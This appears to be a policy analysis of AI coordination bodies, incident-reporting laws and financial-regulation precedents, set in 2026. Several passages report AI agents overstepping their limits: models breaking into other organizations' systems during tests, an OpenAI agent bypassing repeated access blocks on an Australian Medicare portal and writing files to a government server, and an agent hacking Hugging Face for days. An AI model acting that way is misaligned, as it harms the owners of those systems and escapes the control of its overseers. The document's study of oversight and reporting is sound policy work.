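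Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the AI task force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, lists Vance, Bessent, the defense secretary and Sacks among the other members.

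The list is strong in one respect, because it puts Bessent and Sacks, whose disagreement helped stop the May draft, in the same group as Wiles, who can take a dispute to the president the same day. But neither of these reports lists the secretaries of commerce, homeland security or energy, whose departments house CAISI, the export control bureau, CISA and the nuclear weapons laboratories. Clayton may well invite them when he needs them, but it is strange that the announced membership omits the department that took the year's most forceful action.

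The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should be responsible for. Gold reported that the 120 days began on October 15, when the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting, rather than with the announcement on October 4. The report is therefore due by February 12, 2027.

#### The first meeting

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes the work that followed from the first meeting:

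| Work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| A report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" | The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology |
| A working group on carrying out the accord | Clayton and Cairncross |
| A system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Michael |

Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account. Around the same time, the four leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders did not cite any penalty for delays, and Michael had not yet built the system through which companies would report incidents.

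Sacks co-chairs the science advisers' council, which was chosen to write the risk report. In June the council's members included Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which has signed the accord. People who build AI know a lot about its risks, so it would be foolish to exclude them. But if a council with this membership concludes in a report on "accountability" that companies can be left to police themselves, it will need convincing evidence.

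Biosecurity is a welcome addition, since the June order dealt only with cyber risks.

### Dates for six companies

The September accord contained four commitments but no dates. On December 3, the task force's leaders met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed on a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

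| By | Each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

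The controls are meant to keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). That is the right problem to start with, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organizations' systems during tests in the preceding year.

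The commitments vary a lot in what they would change. A safety team would change little at a company that already employs safety researchers, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. An outside auditor could matter much more, depending on what the auditor is allowed to see. But the companies only have to hire auditors by December 31, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract that day, without anyone having examined a model. The standards for the controls are "internal", so each company will apparently write its own, and the companies only have to "aim" to hold the board meeting.

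Microsoft attended the August briefing on the framework but is not among the six. The accord is voluntary, so companies cannot be required to join.

### How far did each effort get?

The five-step test gives quite different results for the order, the export action and the task force.

| Step | Executive Order 14409 | Export controls, June 12 | Super Intelligence Force, to early December |
|---|---|---|---|
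| 1. Meetings | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| 2. Something published | Clearinghouse announced; framework withheld | No public test or threshold | Company dates; its own report is due in February |
| 3. A contested decision | Yes, over the review of models | Unknown | None visible |
| 4. An agency uses its legal powers | Unconfirmed | Yes | No |
| 5. Companies behave differently | Possibly, by sharing models before release | Yes, Anthropic withdrew two models | Promises, the first due on December 31 |

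The order's last entry is uncertain because developers were already sharing models with the government before August. Google, for example, said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Crediting the order would require evidence that developers now share more models, share them earlier, or change models because of what reviewers find.

Supporters of the task force can fairly point to its speed. The accord had no dates when Clayton's group first met, and 49 days later the companies had accepted deadlines for five commitments. FSOC needed more than a year to make its first designations. Clayton needed no statute, and the companies probably answered quickly because they knew he spoke for the president and remembered what had happened to Anthropic in June. Both deadlines, at the end of December and the end of January, fall before the task force's own deadline,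 so its leaders can still report on whether the companies met them.

Skeptics can reply that the task force has so far only obtained dates for promises the companies had already made when they signed the accord, before the task force existed. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. No agency has issued a rule because of the task force, and none of the reported commitments gives the government a right to see an auditor's findings.

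Skeptics and supporters both describe the same few weeks accurately, and they disagree mainly about whether voluntary dates will lead to anything firmer. The skeptics have the better case on what had happened by early December. The supporters' case depends on which companies hired an auditor and what they let the auditor examine, which should be clear in January.

It also depends on what the task force does when a company misses a date, because the accord has no rule for that. Ferguson's FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and ignoring a public promise about safety might count as deception, though this is untested. Commerce could use export controls again, but they are poorly suited to dealing with a late audit. Otherwise, Clayton or Trump could complain publicly, which might work on a company that sells to the government but would be easy to drop if the president's attention moved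 elsewhere.

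## How do other governments coordinate their agencies on AI?

The Super Intelligence Force has only the authority President Trump gives it. Other governments set up their coordination bodies differently. The European Union created its board by law, four British regulators formed a forum by agreement, and China put its commission inside the ruling party.

| Body | Basis | Members | Own power over companies | Clearest result |
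|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Board | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | One representative from each of 27 member states | None | Approval of two codes of practice, 2025 and 2026 |
| UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) | Voluntary agreement, 2020 | Four regulators | None | Joint advice to 17 organizations |
| UK cabinet committee on AI | Prime minister's decision, November 2026 | Ministers, with the prime minister as chair | None | Too new to judge |
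| Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters | Statute, 2025 | The whole cabinet, with the prime minister as chair | None | A national AI plan, 2025 |
| China's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Communist Party decision | Senior leaders, with Xi Jinping as chair | Through its office, which is also the internet regulator | Binding rules on generative AI, 2023 |

### A board of 27 governments

The EU's AI Act splits enforcement between two levels of government. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the developers of general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. National authorities supervise most other uses, such as software that screens job applicants. If the authorities didn't coordinate, a company selling one product across the EU could face 27 interpretations of the same law.

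The Board advises on guidelines and draft rules and helps national authorities apply the act consistently, according to the European Commission. It cannot overrule the Commission, which can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the Board.

The AI Office also serves as the Board's secretariat, so national officials get their papers from the people they are supposed to advise. This probably makes them better informed, but they are also likely to spend much of their time reacting to the Commission's drafts.

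The EU's AI Board met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026, twice in every half-year. Unlike the White House AI Council, it publishes minutes. The minutes for March 24, 2025 (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025) list every member state except Romania as present at a session of almost seven hours.

The chair of the EU AI Board has rotated among the member states every six months, so each chair runs two meetings. Some governments wanted an elected chair instead, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that the member states had failed to agree on how to make the change. Cyprus took its turn as chair for the eighth meeting in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. Rotation gives small states a turn, but a chair with two meetings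 can't follow a difficult subject for long.

The decision easiest to trace to the Board is its approval of the code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote the code, which tells developers how they can meet the act's requirements, including those on serious risks from the most capable models. The act requires both the AI Office and the Board to assess whether such a code is adequate, and they approved this one on August 1, 2025, the day before the requirements took effect.

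Approval gave companies that signed the code a recognized way to show they were complying with the law. It doesn't explain why they signed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all announced in July that they would, and Meta had already refused. The Board may have had more influence earlier, since the experts knew that national governments would have to accept the final text.

Governments had a more visible part in the second code, on labeling AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), the draft presented in March 2026 included contributions that member states submitted through the Board. The Board and the Commission approved the final version on July 9. Finding out how much the governments changed would require comparing their comments with successive drafts.

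The best example of coordination in the ordinary sense may be a less prominent document, a joint set of answers on how the AI Act and the EU's rules on medical devices fit together. One of the Board's subgroups wrote it with the corresponding group for medical devices. Different officials oversee the two laws, and the maker of an AI system that reads medical scans has to follow both. The answers aren't binding, but manufacturers no longer have to reconcile two sets of advice on their own.

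### Four regulators without a statute

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so its regulators apply existing laws to AI. Four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection), Ofcom (communications) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The forum began in July 2020. The FCA moved from observer to full member in April 2021, according to its *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* page. No law created the forum, and its members cannot give one another orders.

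The forum has a chief executive and a core team of 16. Its main AI project in 2024 was the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year, government-funded advice service. A company whose question involved more than one regulator could get free informal advice from all four at once. One case concerned an online health forum that used AI, which raised questions of data protection, online safety and consumer law.

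The service advised 17 organizations, according to the DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025). That is a modest number for four regulators in a year, though other companies can learn from the anonymized cases they published. The service required the regulators to work out what to tell a particular company, which is harder than agreeing on principles. But the advice was informal, so a company could not treat it as a promise about enforcement.

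The annual report also estimates that joint research on AI saved each regulator about £200,000, or £800,000 in all. The research included surveys of 4,000 consumers and 750 organizations that develop or use generative AI. The saving is plausible if all four regulators would otherwise have paid for similar surveys. The DRCF also presents 3.1 million LinkedIn impressions as part of its impact, but they are weak evidence that its work had any effect.

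In March 2026 the forum published a paper on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* (2026) notes that the paper does not set policy. *DRCF*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst, says all four regulators agree that existing British law covers agents. Companies can use that statement, but the regulators gave up nothing by making it, since each keeps the powers it had before. One would expect this kind of agreement from negative coordination. The forum's plan for the following year (DRCF, 2026) includes research on what consumers think of AI risks and a review of the regulatory measures for managing them.

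The forum's members came closest to using legal powers together in a case mainly about advertising. Google had made binding commitments to the competition authority about its plans to change how advertisers track users of its Chrome browser. Stricter privacy could have strengthened Google against its rivals, so the competition and data protection regulators monitored the commitments together. Only the competition authority could enforce them, and the two regulators might well have cooperated without the forum.

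### When the head of government takes the chair

#### Britain's central AI bodies

None of the DRCF's four regulators is responsible for addressing the dangers of frontier models in general. That job fell to central government, where a team in the science department kept a register of AI risks. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's answer to Parliament, describes the register as covering risks from national security to the economy, including scenarios in which people lose control of AI. But the team depended on other departments for information, and the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* only "encourages" departments to keep a log of AI risks and share it.

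In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded the science department, according to The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*. He moved the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, into a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. That office also houses a new AI Taskforce, chaired by former science minister Patrick Vallance, which is meant to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* emphasizes growth and better public services.

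*Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026) reports that the taskforce answers to the UK's top civil servant and the AI minister, while Vallance, its chair, answers directly to the prime minister. He can therefore take disputes to the prime minister quickly, but it is somewhat unclear who runs the taskforce from day to day.

That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions during tests. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, announced £115 million for two programs, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Six months earlier, a member of Parliament had asked how departments were coordinating their preparations for a loss of control. The funding is better evidence of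 action than another strategy would be, though it came from the defense investment plan, not the taskforce.

By October the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working together on how to respond to such incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also reported that two pilots had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. That total doesn't show how many were serious or how many an ordinary scan would have found.

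On November 30 Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair himself. Zhang (2026), in *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, writes that he told members of Parliament AI research might be approaching a stage at which people played little or no part in it. By convention, a cabinet committee's decision has the same force as one by the full cabinet, and a minister who can't support it in public is expected to resign. The committee can therefore settle disputes between departments in a way that the risk team could not. It has much less power over the DRCF's members, because the law makes them independent of ministers in individual cases.

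#### Japan and India

Japan's prime minister also chairs its coordinating body, the AI Strategic Headquarters, which was created by a 2025 law and includes every cabinet minister. The law took full effect in September 2025, and the cabinet approved a national AI plan by the end of December. The headquarters may be able to make ministries cooperate. The law also lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but it contains no penalties, even for companies that ignore the guidance.

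India's government proposed an AI Governance Group in guidelines published in November 2025. The group would bring together ministries and regulators, with advice from a committee of experts. The guidelines gave it no legal powers, and the government saw no immediate need for a new AI law. The group would thus resemble the DRCF with ministries added, but its record is too short to compare with the others.

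#### China's party commission

China's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission is a Communist Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, the party leader and president. Its office and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, are the same organization under two names, so the officials who prepare the commission's meetings also write rules and supervise companies. Because Xi chairs the commission, a ministry that obstructs these officials risks being seen as obstructing him.

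China's ministries still seem to bargain over AI rules. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration alone published draft rules for generative AI, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. It issued the final version in July with six other agencies, including the economic planning agency and the science ministry. That version required companies only to take effective steps to improve their data, and it exempted systems not offered to the public in China. The agencies that promote industry probably won these concessions, although companies and academics had also criticized the draft. The commission publishes too little about its meetings to confirm that the agencies disagreed.

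The rules changed what companies did. A developer whose chatbot could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register the chatbot with the regulator. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services. China's Cyberspace Administration has since issued more rules with other departments, including rules on labeling AI-generated content, on AI that imitates human companions and on AI agents (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*).

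By the five-step test, this is the strongest record of any body in the table. But the 2023 rules concentrate on what a chatbot may say, and require its output to uphold "core socialist values". The party has always cared deeply about controlling speech, so the ministries had little reason to doubt that Xi wanted results. The ministries might move more slowly on a danger he had not made a priority. Xi also chairs several other commissions and can't follow each one closely.

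### Scoring coordination in 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues tried to compare such arrangements systematically. They led a study for the World Internet Conference, an organization based in Beijing, that assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI. The researchers used public documents available up to the end of August 2026. For coordination and regulation they asked seven yes-or-no questions:

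1. Does the country have a national coordinating body or lead department for AI?
2. Has it documented that body's responsibilities or procedures?
3. Does a regulator have formal powers over AI?
4. Is there a national AI safety institute or an equivalent?
5. Has the coordinating body published records of meetings, decisions or other work since 2024?
6. Has the regulator published guidance, reports or enforcement decisions since 2024?
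7. Have several departments jointly issued rules, investigated or taken action?

The answers put each country in one of five tiers.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Yes to all seven |
| A | A coordinating body and a regulator, with published work from at least one of them; or just one of the two, with published work from the coordinating body and joint action by departments |
| B | A coordinating body or a regulator, and yes to question 5, 6 or 7 |
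| C | A coordinating body, a regulator or a safety institute |
| D | None of these |

More than half of the countries (at least 13) reached tier S or A, which the study calls "relatively stable arrangements". The scoring is stricter than a count of councils, because a country gets only a C for having a body that merely exists.

A country can still earn an A without achieving much. It would get one if it had a regulator with some powers over AI and a committee that met once, noted that every ministry was making good progress, and published the minutes. A country whose committee forced a reluctant ministry to change its rules could score lower if it kept the committee's records secret. None of the seven questions covers whether a ministry gave anything up or a company changed its behavior.

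In the same study, only around 40% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents and coordinating in an emergency, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. So many governments have a structure for coordination but no dependable way for it to learn of an incident. The study concludes that the main question is now whether institutions can work together, rather than whether they exist. The tiers alone can't show whether countries with a high coordination score also handled real incidents faster, so checking that would be a natural next step.

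The study scores individual countries, so it also leaves out the EU's Board, which coordinates between countries. It does count EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy.

### What another country could copy

The EU's AI Board has one seat per member government because those governments enforce much of the AI Act themselves. American federal agencies all belong to one government, so the closer US parallel would be a board of states, several of which have passed their own AI laws. But any country could copy the practice of publishing minutes, or the rule that a board must give a public verdict on a particular document.

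Burnham could close a department and move the AI Security Institute within weeks of taking office because a British prime minister can reorganize departments without an act of Parliament. An American president could not abolish the Commerce Department without Congress. A president could chair an AI council, as he chairs the NSC, but its decisions would not bind cabinet secretaries the way collective responsibility binds British ministers, and Congress would still control their budgets. Burnham's successor could undo the British arrangement just as easily.

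American regulators could set up a body like the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) at any time, without constitutional change. Like the DRCF, it would probably produce shared research and joint advice but few hard decisions.

Xi has authority over ministries because the party controls senior appointments and no court or legislature can stop him. No democracy could copy this arrangement, and few would want to. But agencies in a democracy can still issue a joint rule, as the two American regulators did for cars.

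The Chinese commission and the EU's Board both have their secretariats inside organizations with legal power over AI companies, so the staff who prepare the members' discussions work alongside the people who can act on the results. This arrangement doesn't depend on either constitution. The DRCF and the Japanese headquarters lack it, and neither has produced a binding rule for AI developers. Four bodies are far too few to prove that the location of the secretariat made the difference. The United States also has no agency with general authority over AI developers that could house an American council's staff.

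## What information must a coordinating body be able to demand?

A council whose staff have no legal power over AI developers can still be useful if the staff know what the developers know. They can learn it from what member agencies already hold, from what companies volunteer, or from reports that companies must file by law. Financial regulators have used all three sources for much longer than anyone in AI has, and each has sometimes proved inadequate.

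Member agencies often can't share their data. *Fixing financial data to assess systemic risk* (Feldberg, 2020) explains that an agency may have collected data under a law that allows only one use, or bought it under a subscription that doesn't cover other agencies. Some agencies also prefer not to share. Randy Quarles, then a Federal Reserve governor, remarked that when agencies share more data, "more people will have an opinion," which may differ from the view of the officials in charge.

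Companies that volunteer information choose what to show. Under the 2026 voluntary framework, for example, a developer decides whether to submit a model. Companies with the most to hide have the most reason not to take part, so those that do will tend to look safer than the industry as a whole.

Even complete mandatory reports can be useless if nobody can combine them. Before the 2008 crisis, Citigroup had grown through so many mergers that it couldn't answer simple questions about its exposure to subprime mortgages. Regulators sometimes define basic financial terms differently, so even two accurate reports may be impossible to combine.

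### The Office of Financial Research

When Congress created FSOC in 2010, it also created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) inside the Treasury to find out "who owes what to whom" across the financial system. The 1998 failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had shown why this mattered. The fund had borrowed and lent through deals with 75 firms, many of which reportedly didn't know the extent of its dealings with the others, according to the OFR's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024).

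On paper, the OFR has broad powers to demand information. The U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units* lets the OFR require reports from any financial company to judge whether the company or its market threatens financial stability. The OFR can also issue a subpoena if its director finds in writing that it needs the data and has coordinated with the company's regulator. A court can enforce the subpoena and punish a refusal as contempt.

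The OFR must use other agencies' data whenever possible before it demands a report from a company. This spares companies from reporting the same thing twice, but it leaves the OFR dependent on agencies that are reluctant to share. Feldberg writes that the OFR negotiated for several years to get large banks' stress-test data from the Federal Reserve. By 2020 the OFR had signed more than 50 data-sharing agreements.

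The OFR can also set data standards. If a regulator hasn't adopted a standard within three years, the OFR may collect the data itself in the form it wants. This is a strong default rule, but by December 2020 the OFR had set no standards by regulation apart from one rule on a single market, so the three-year deadline had had little chance to take effect.

Standards such as a shared company identifier let analysts combine reports from different firms. Suppose three banks each report a $4 billion loan, one to "Harbor Fund", one to "Harbor Master LP" and one to "HML Cayman". An analyst who doesn't know that these are the same borrower will see three moderate loans instead of a $12 billion debt. The Office of Financial Research (OFR) helped launch the legal entity identifier, a global code that would be the same in all three reports. More than 1.7 million companies had one by late 2020. The Commodity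 Futures Trading Commission required it in derivatives markets, but other US regulators held back because they had older identifiers of their own. The OFR's *Sizing the U.S. Cross-Border Repo Market* (2026) reports that analysts still had to work out some firms' home countries by hand from their legal names.

### Thirteen years to see one market

The OFR's longest struggle was over repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a firm sells securities and agrees to buy them back, usually very soon and at a slightly higher price. This amounts to a short-term loan with the securities as collateral.

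Regulators could see most of this market, but not the deals two firms made directly, without a clearinghouse or custodian. Hedge funds borrow heavily through such deals. The investment bank Bear Stearns had collapsed in 2008 because lenders pulled out of them.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012 | The OFR points out the gap in its first annual report |
| 2014 | FSOC recommends that its members work with the OFR to fill it |
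| 2015 | Nine bank holding companies take part in a voluntary repo pilot |
| 2016 | FSOC calls for a permanent collection |
| 2019 | The OFR begins collecting data on centrally cleared repos only |
| September 2019 and March 2020 | Stress hits the repo market, and regulators can't see large parts of it |
| May 2024 | The OFR adopts a rule on the missing part |
| December 2024 | Securities dealers begin reporting |
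| July 2025 | Other large firms join them, and the data are complete |

The gap caused problems in March 2020, when officials couldn't tell who was selling billions of dollars' worth of Treasury bonds or who had borrowed too much against them. The Federal Reserve calmed the market by lending enormous sums and committing to buy assets it had never bought before. Feldberg thinks better information might have allowed a more targeted response, which is plausible but hard to test.

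The 2024 rule requires daily reports from firms with more than $10 billion of this borrowing. The Office of Financial Research (OFR) expected about 40 firms to account for more than 90% of the activity. Its *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) put the newly visible part of the market at $5.0 trillion a day, compared with an estimate of $2.3 trillion for late 2021. A Risk.net article, *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected*, treated the difference as the regulators' error. That is a little unfair, because the market may have grown between the two estimates and the new data include many loans in foreign currencies. The estimate for the whole repo market rose by only about $700 billion, to $12.6 trillion.

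The Office of Financial Research (2026) has since used the data to answer questions that nobody could answer before, finding that about $2.1 trillion of repos are between companies in the same corporate group. The finding is useful, but it is still two or three steps short of a regulator changing a firm's behavior.

Feldberg, a former OFR official, blames the long delay on weak support from the Treasury, resistance from industry and some FSOC members, and cuts of more than a third to the office's staff and budget in Trump's first term. The Congressional Research Service reports a plan to cut the staff further, from 196 employees in fiscal 2025 to 72 in 2026. In 2025 the House voted to remove most of the funding for FSOC and the OFR, but the provision did not become law. If the OFR closed, another agency would have to take over the new repo collection, and it isn't clear that any has the authority.

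### Does an unused subpoena matter?

By December 2020, ten years after Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR), it had never used its power to subpoena a financial company. Defenders of such a power usually argue that companies cooperate because they know it exists. That may be part of why banks joined the 2015 pilot, but the Federal Reserve, which supervises them, also helped organize it. The pilot didn't lead to permanent data collection for almost a decade, until a reporting rule closed the gap.

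The threat of a subpoena works only if companies believe it. The directors of the Office of Financial Research (OFR) have reported to political appointees at the Treasury, some of whom wanted a much smaller office. A company's lawyers could reasonably have guessed that the office would never issue one.

A subpoena, which the Chemical Safety Board can issue and the Cyber Safety Review Board could not, is good for getting an answer from a known company about a known event. Officials can use regular reports to work out which of several hundred hedge funds to ask about, which they can't do with a subpoena.

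An AI council would want both a reporting duty and subpoena power. If Congress granted only one, the reporting duty looks more valuable, because it doesn't depend on an official being willing to confront a company. Subpoena power would still be worth having for when a company refuses to explain a serious incident, even if that happens once in ten years.

### What AI developers have to report

No US federal law specifically requires AI developers to report dangerous incidents. The closest equivalent was a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has been revoked. Two states and the European Union have since required some incident reporting.

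| | What developers report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents"; large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
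| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible fixes | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| 2023 federal duty, revoked in January 2025 | Training plans, security measures, who holds the model's weights, and results of safety tests | Commerce Department | Ongoing; a proposed rule would have made it quarterly |

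Unlike the others, the federal duty required reports on models before anything went wrong. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and operators of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were. Officials would have learned from these reports which companies to watch, much as they do from the repo data. But the duty set no deadline for reporting an accident, and Commerce never finished the rule on quarterly reports.

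California's law defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over it, counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A near miss with no injuries and no deception would often fall outside this definition.

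These reports don't automatically reach a US coordination body. California's emergency office may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to. From 2027 it must publish an anonymized annual summary, which is too slow for an emergency. The Super Intelligence Force has asked for its own early warning channel, so a developer could soon be reporting the same event to California, New York, Brussels and the White House, with a different deadline for each. The EU comes closest to a direct route, because the AI Office receives the reports and is also the AI Board's secretariat.

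The risk assessments will also be hard to compare. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that SB 53 and the EU's act call for such assessments but leave the methods largely undefined. The EU's code calls for "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are. One developer could estimate the chance that its model helps a novice make a pathogen, while another describes the same danger in words. Even if both were honest, officials couldn't tell which model was more dangerous. The three Harbor loans posed the same problem, but it was easier to solve there because a company has a legal name to identify it by.

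### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a restricted part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent bypassed repeated access blocks, reached nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments, 84 days later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

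The known damage was small, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. But for 12 weeks Australian officials had no reason to look for the files it had left on their server, close the security hole it had used or save logs that might otherwise have been deleted. A criminal who found the same hole in July could have used it too. Officials also had no reason to check other government systems, three of which might have been compromised, as *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

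If OpenAI had discovered the breach the same day, a 72-hour limit would have expired on June 21 and a 15-day limit on July 3. But probably none of the laws in the table would have applied. Nobody was hurt, so the breach probably fell short of California's definition, and New York's law wasn't yet in force. The EU's act mainly covers serious harm and wouldn't ordinarily apply to an event in Australia. Even a report to California would have gone to a state office with no duty to notify the Australian government. A rule requiring developers to promptly tell the owner of any system their agents break into would have helped Australia more than any of these reports.

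Deadlines that run from discovery also give more time to developers that monitor their agents badly. An OpenAI agent spent days breaking into the technology company Hugging Face before OpenAI noticed, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The law could also require developers to review their agents' logs on a schedule.

Faster notice from OpenAI would not have guaranteed a fast response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays in Canberra. Services Australia took at least 50 days to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 data breaches over seven years, according to an audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

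### An early warning system borrowed from banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a reporting system for models that developers use internally, before or instead of releasing them. Developers' own test teams, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, thefts, and hidden flaws in a model's training. A government clearinghouse would sort the reports by severity and send each to a standing group of specialists, for example on cyber or biological threats. Each group would have agreed in advance how to respond, such as by cutting a model off from the network or taking an extreme case to the National Security Council.

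The clearinghouse would also look for patterns that no company can see alone. If the same jailbreak worked on models from two developers within a short period, that would suggest a shared weakness. The same reasoning applies to the OFR's work on repos, since each lender to Long-Term Capital Management knew only about its own deals.

The other half of the proposal adapts Basel III, the international rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously it acts and one for how many systems and people it can affect. A higher score, fewer independent tests, or less stable behavior under attack would trigger tighter controls.

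Mehta's worked example shows how using upper estimates for undisclosed capabilities could reward openness. A hypothetical research agent has 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, an autonomy factor of 0.70 and a reach factor of 0.15, which multiply to a score of 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the true factors could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. The clearinghouse uses those upper figures, which raises the score to about 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and puts the agent in the strictest tier.

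This is a clever way to deal with companies that choose what to share, because it penalizes them for hiding information. But it works only if they can't leave, and Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, so a developer that disliked its score could withdraw. The thresholds are also illustrative, and nobody yet knows how to measure autonomy or reach well enough to defend a number in court, as FSOC had to do against MetLife.

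Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and that CAISI do the technical work, but acknowledges that neither has a mandate to require the reports. The bureau already struggles to process export licenses on time, so it is an odd choice to receive urgent warnings.

#### Trade secrets

Developers will object that reports could expose their methods to competitors. Mehta would leave model weights, users' data and commercially sensitive details out of the reports, and limit by law what officials may do with the rest. Financial firms raised similar worries about the repo rule, and the OFR promised to publish only anonymized, aggregated or masked data. A similar arrangement seems workable for AI.

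Protecting technical secrets may not be enough to win developers over. Mengesha argues that companies like to keep their plans vague because it gives them room to bargain with regulators and rivals. He proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and agencies would file "if-then" plans for particular emergencies, and a public authority would check whether the plans fit together. These plans needn't contain technical secrets, but a company that has written down when it would shut off a model has less freedom to decide otherwise later.

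#### Leaks

Mehta's specialist groups would have many readers, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The groups would include outside experts and rotating staff from the AI companies, who would have to step aside when a conflict arose. The Cyber Safety Review Board drew criticism for the same arrangement. Staff who had read about a rival's failure would still know about it when they returned to their own companies.

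Mehta warns that a government could also misuse safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities or punish companies that are out of favor. The proposed protections include penalties for misuse, an oversight board with seats for companies and civil society, and an end date for the system unless the legislature renews it. The end date would protect developers from an abusive clearinghouse, but they could also use each renewal to lobby the legislature to end a useful one.

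#### Theft

A clearinghouse would hold a list of ways to defeat the world's most capable AI models. Mehta's reports would contain "exploit traces" and details of each developer's access controls, which a foreign intelligence service would badly want. The paper examines seven failure modes, but theft of the pooled reports isn't one of them.

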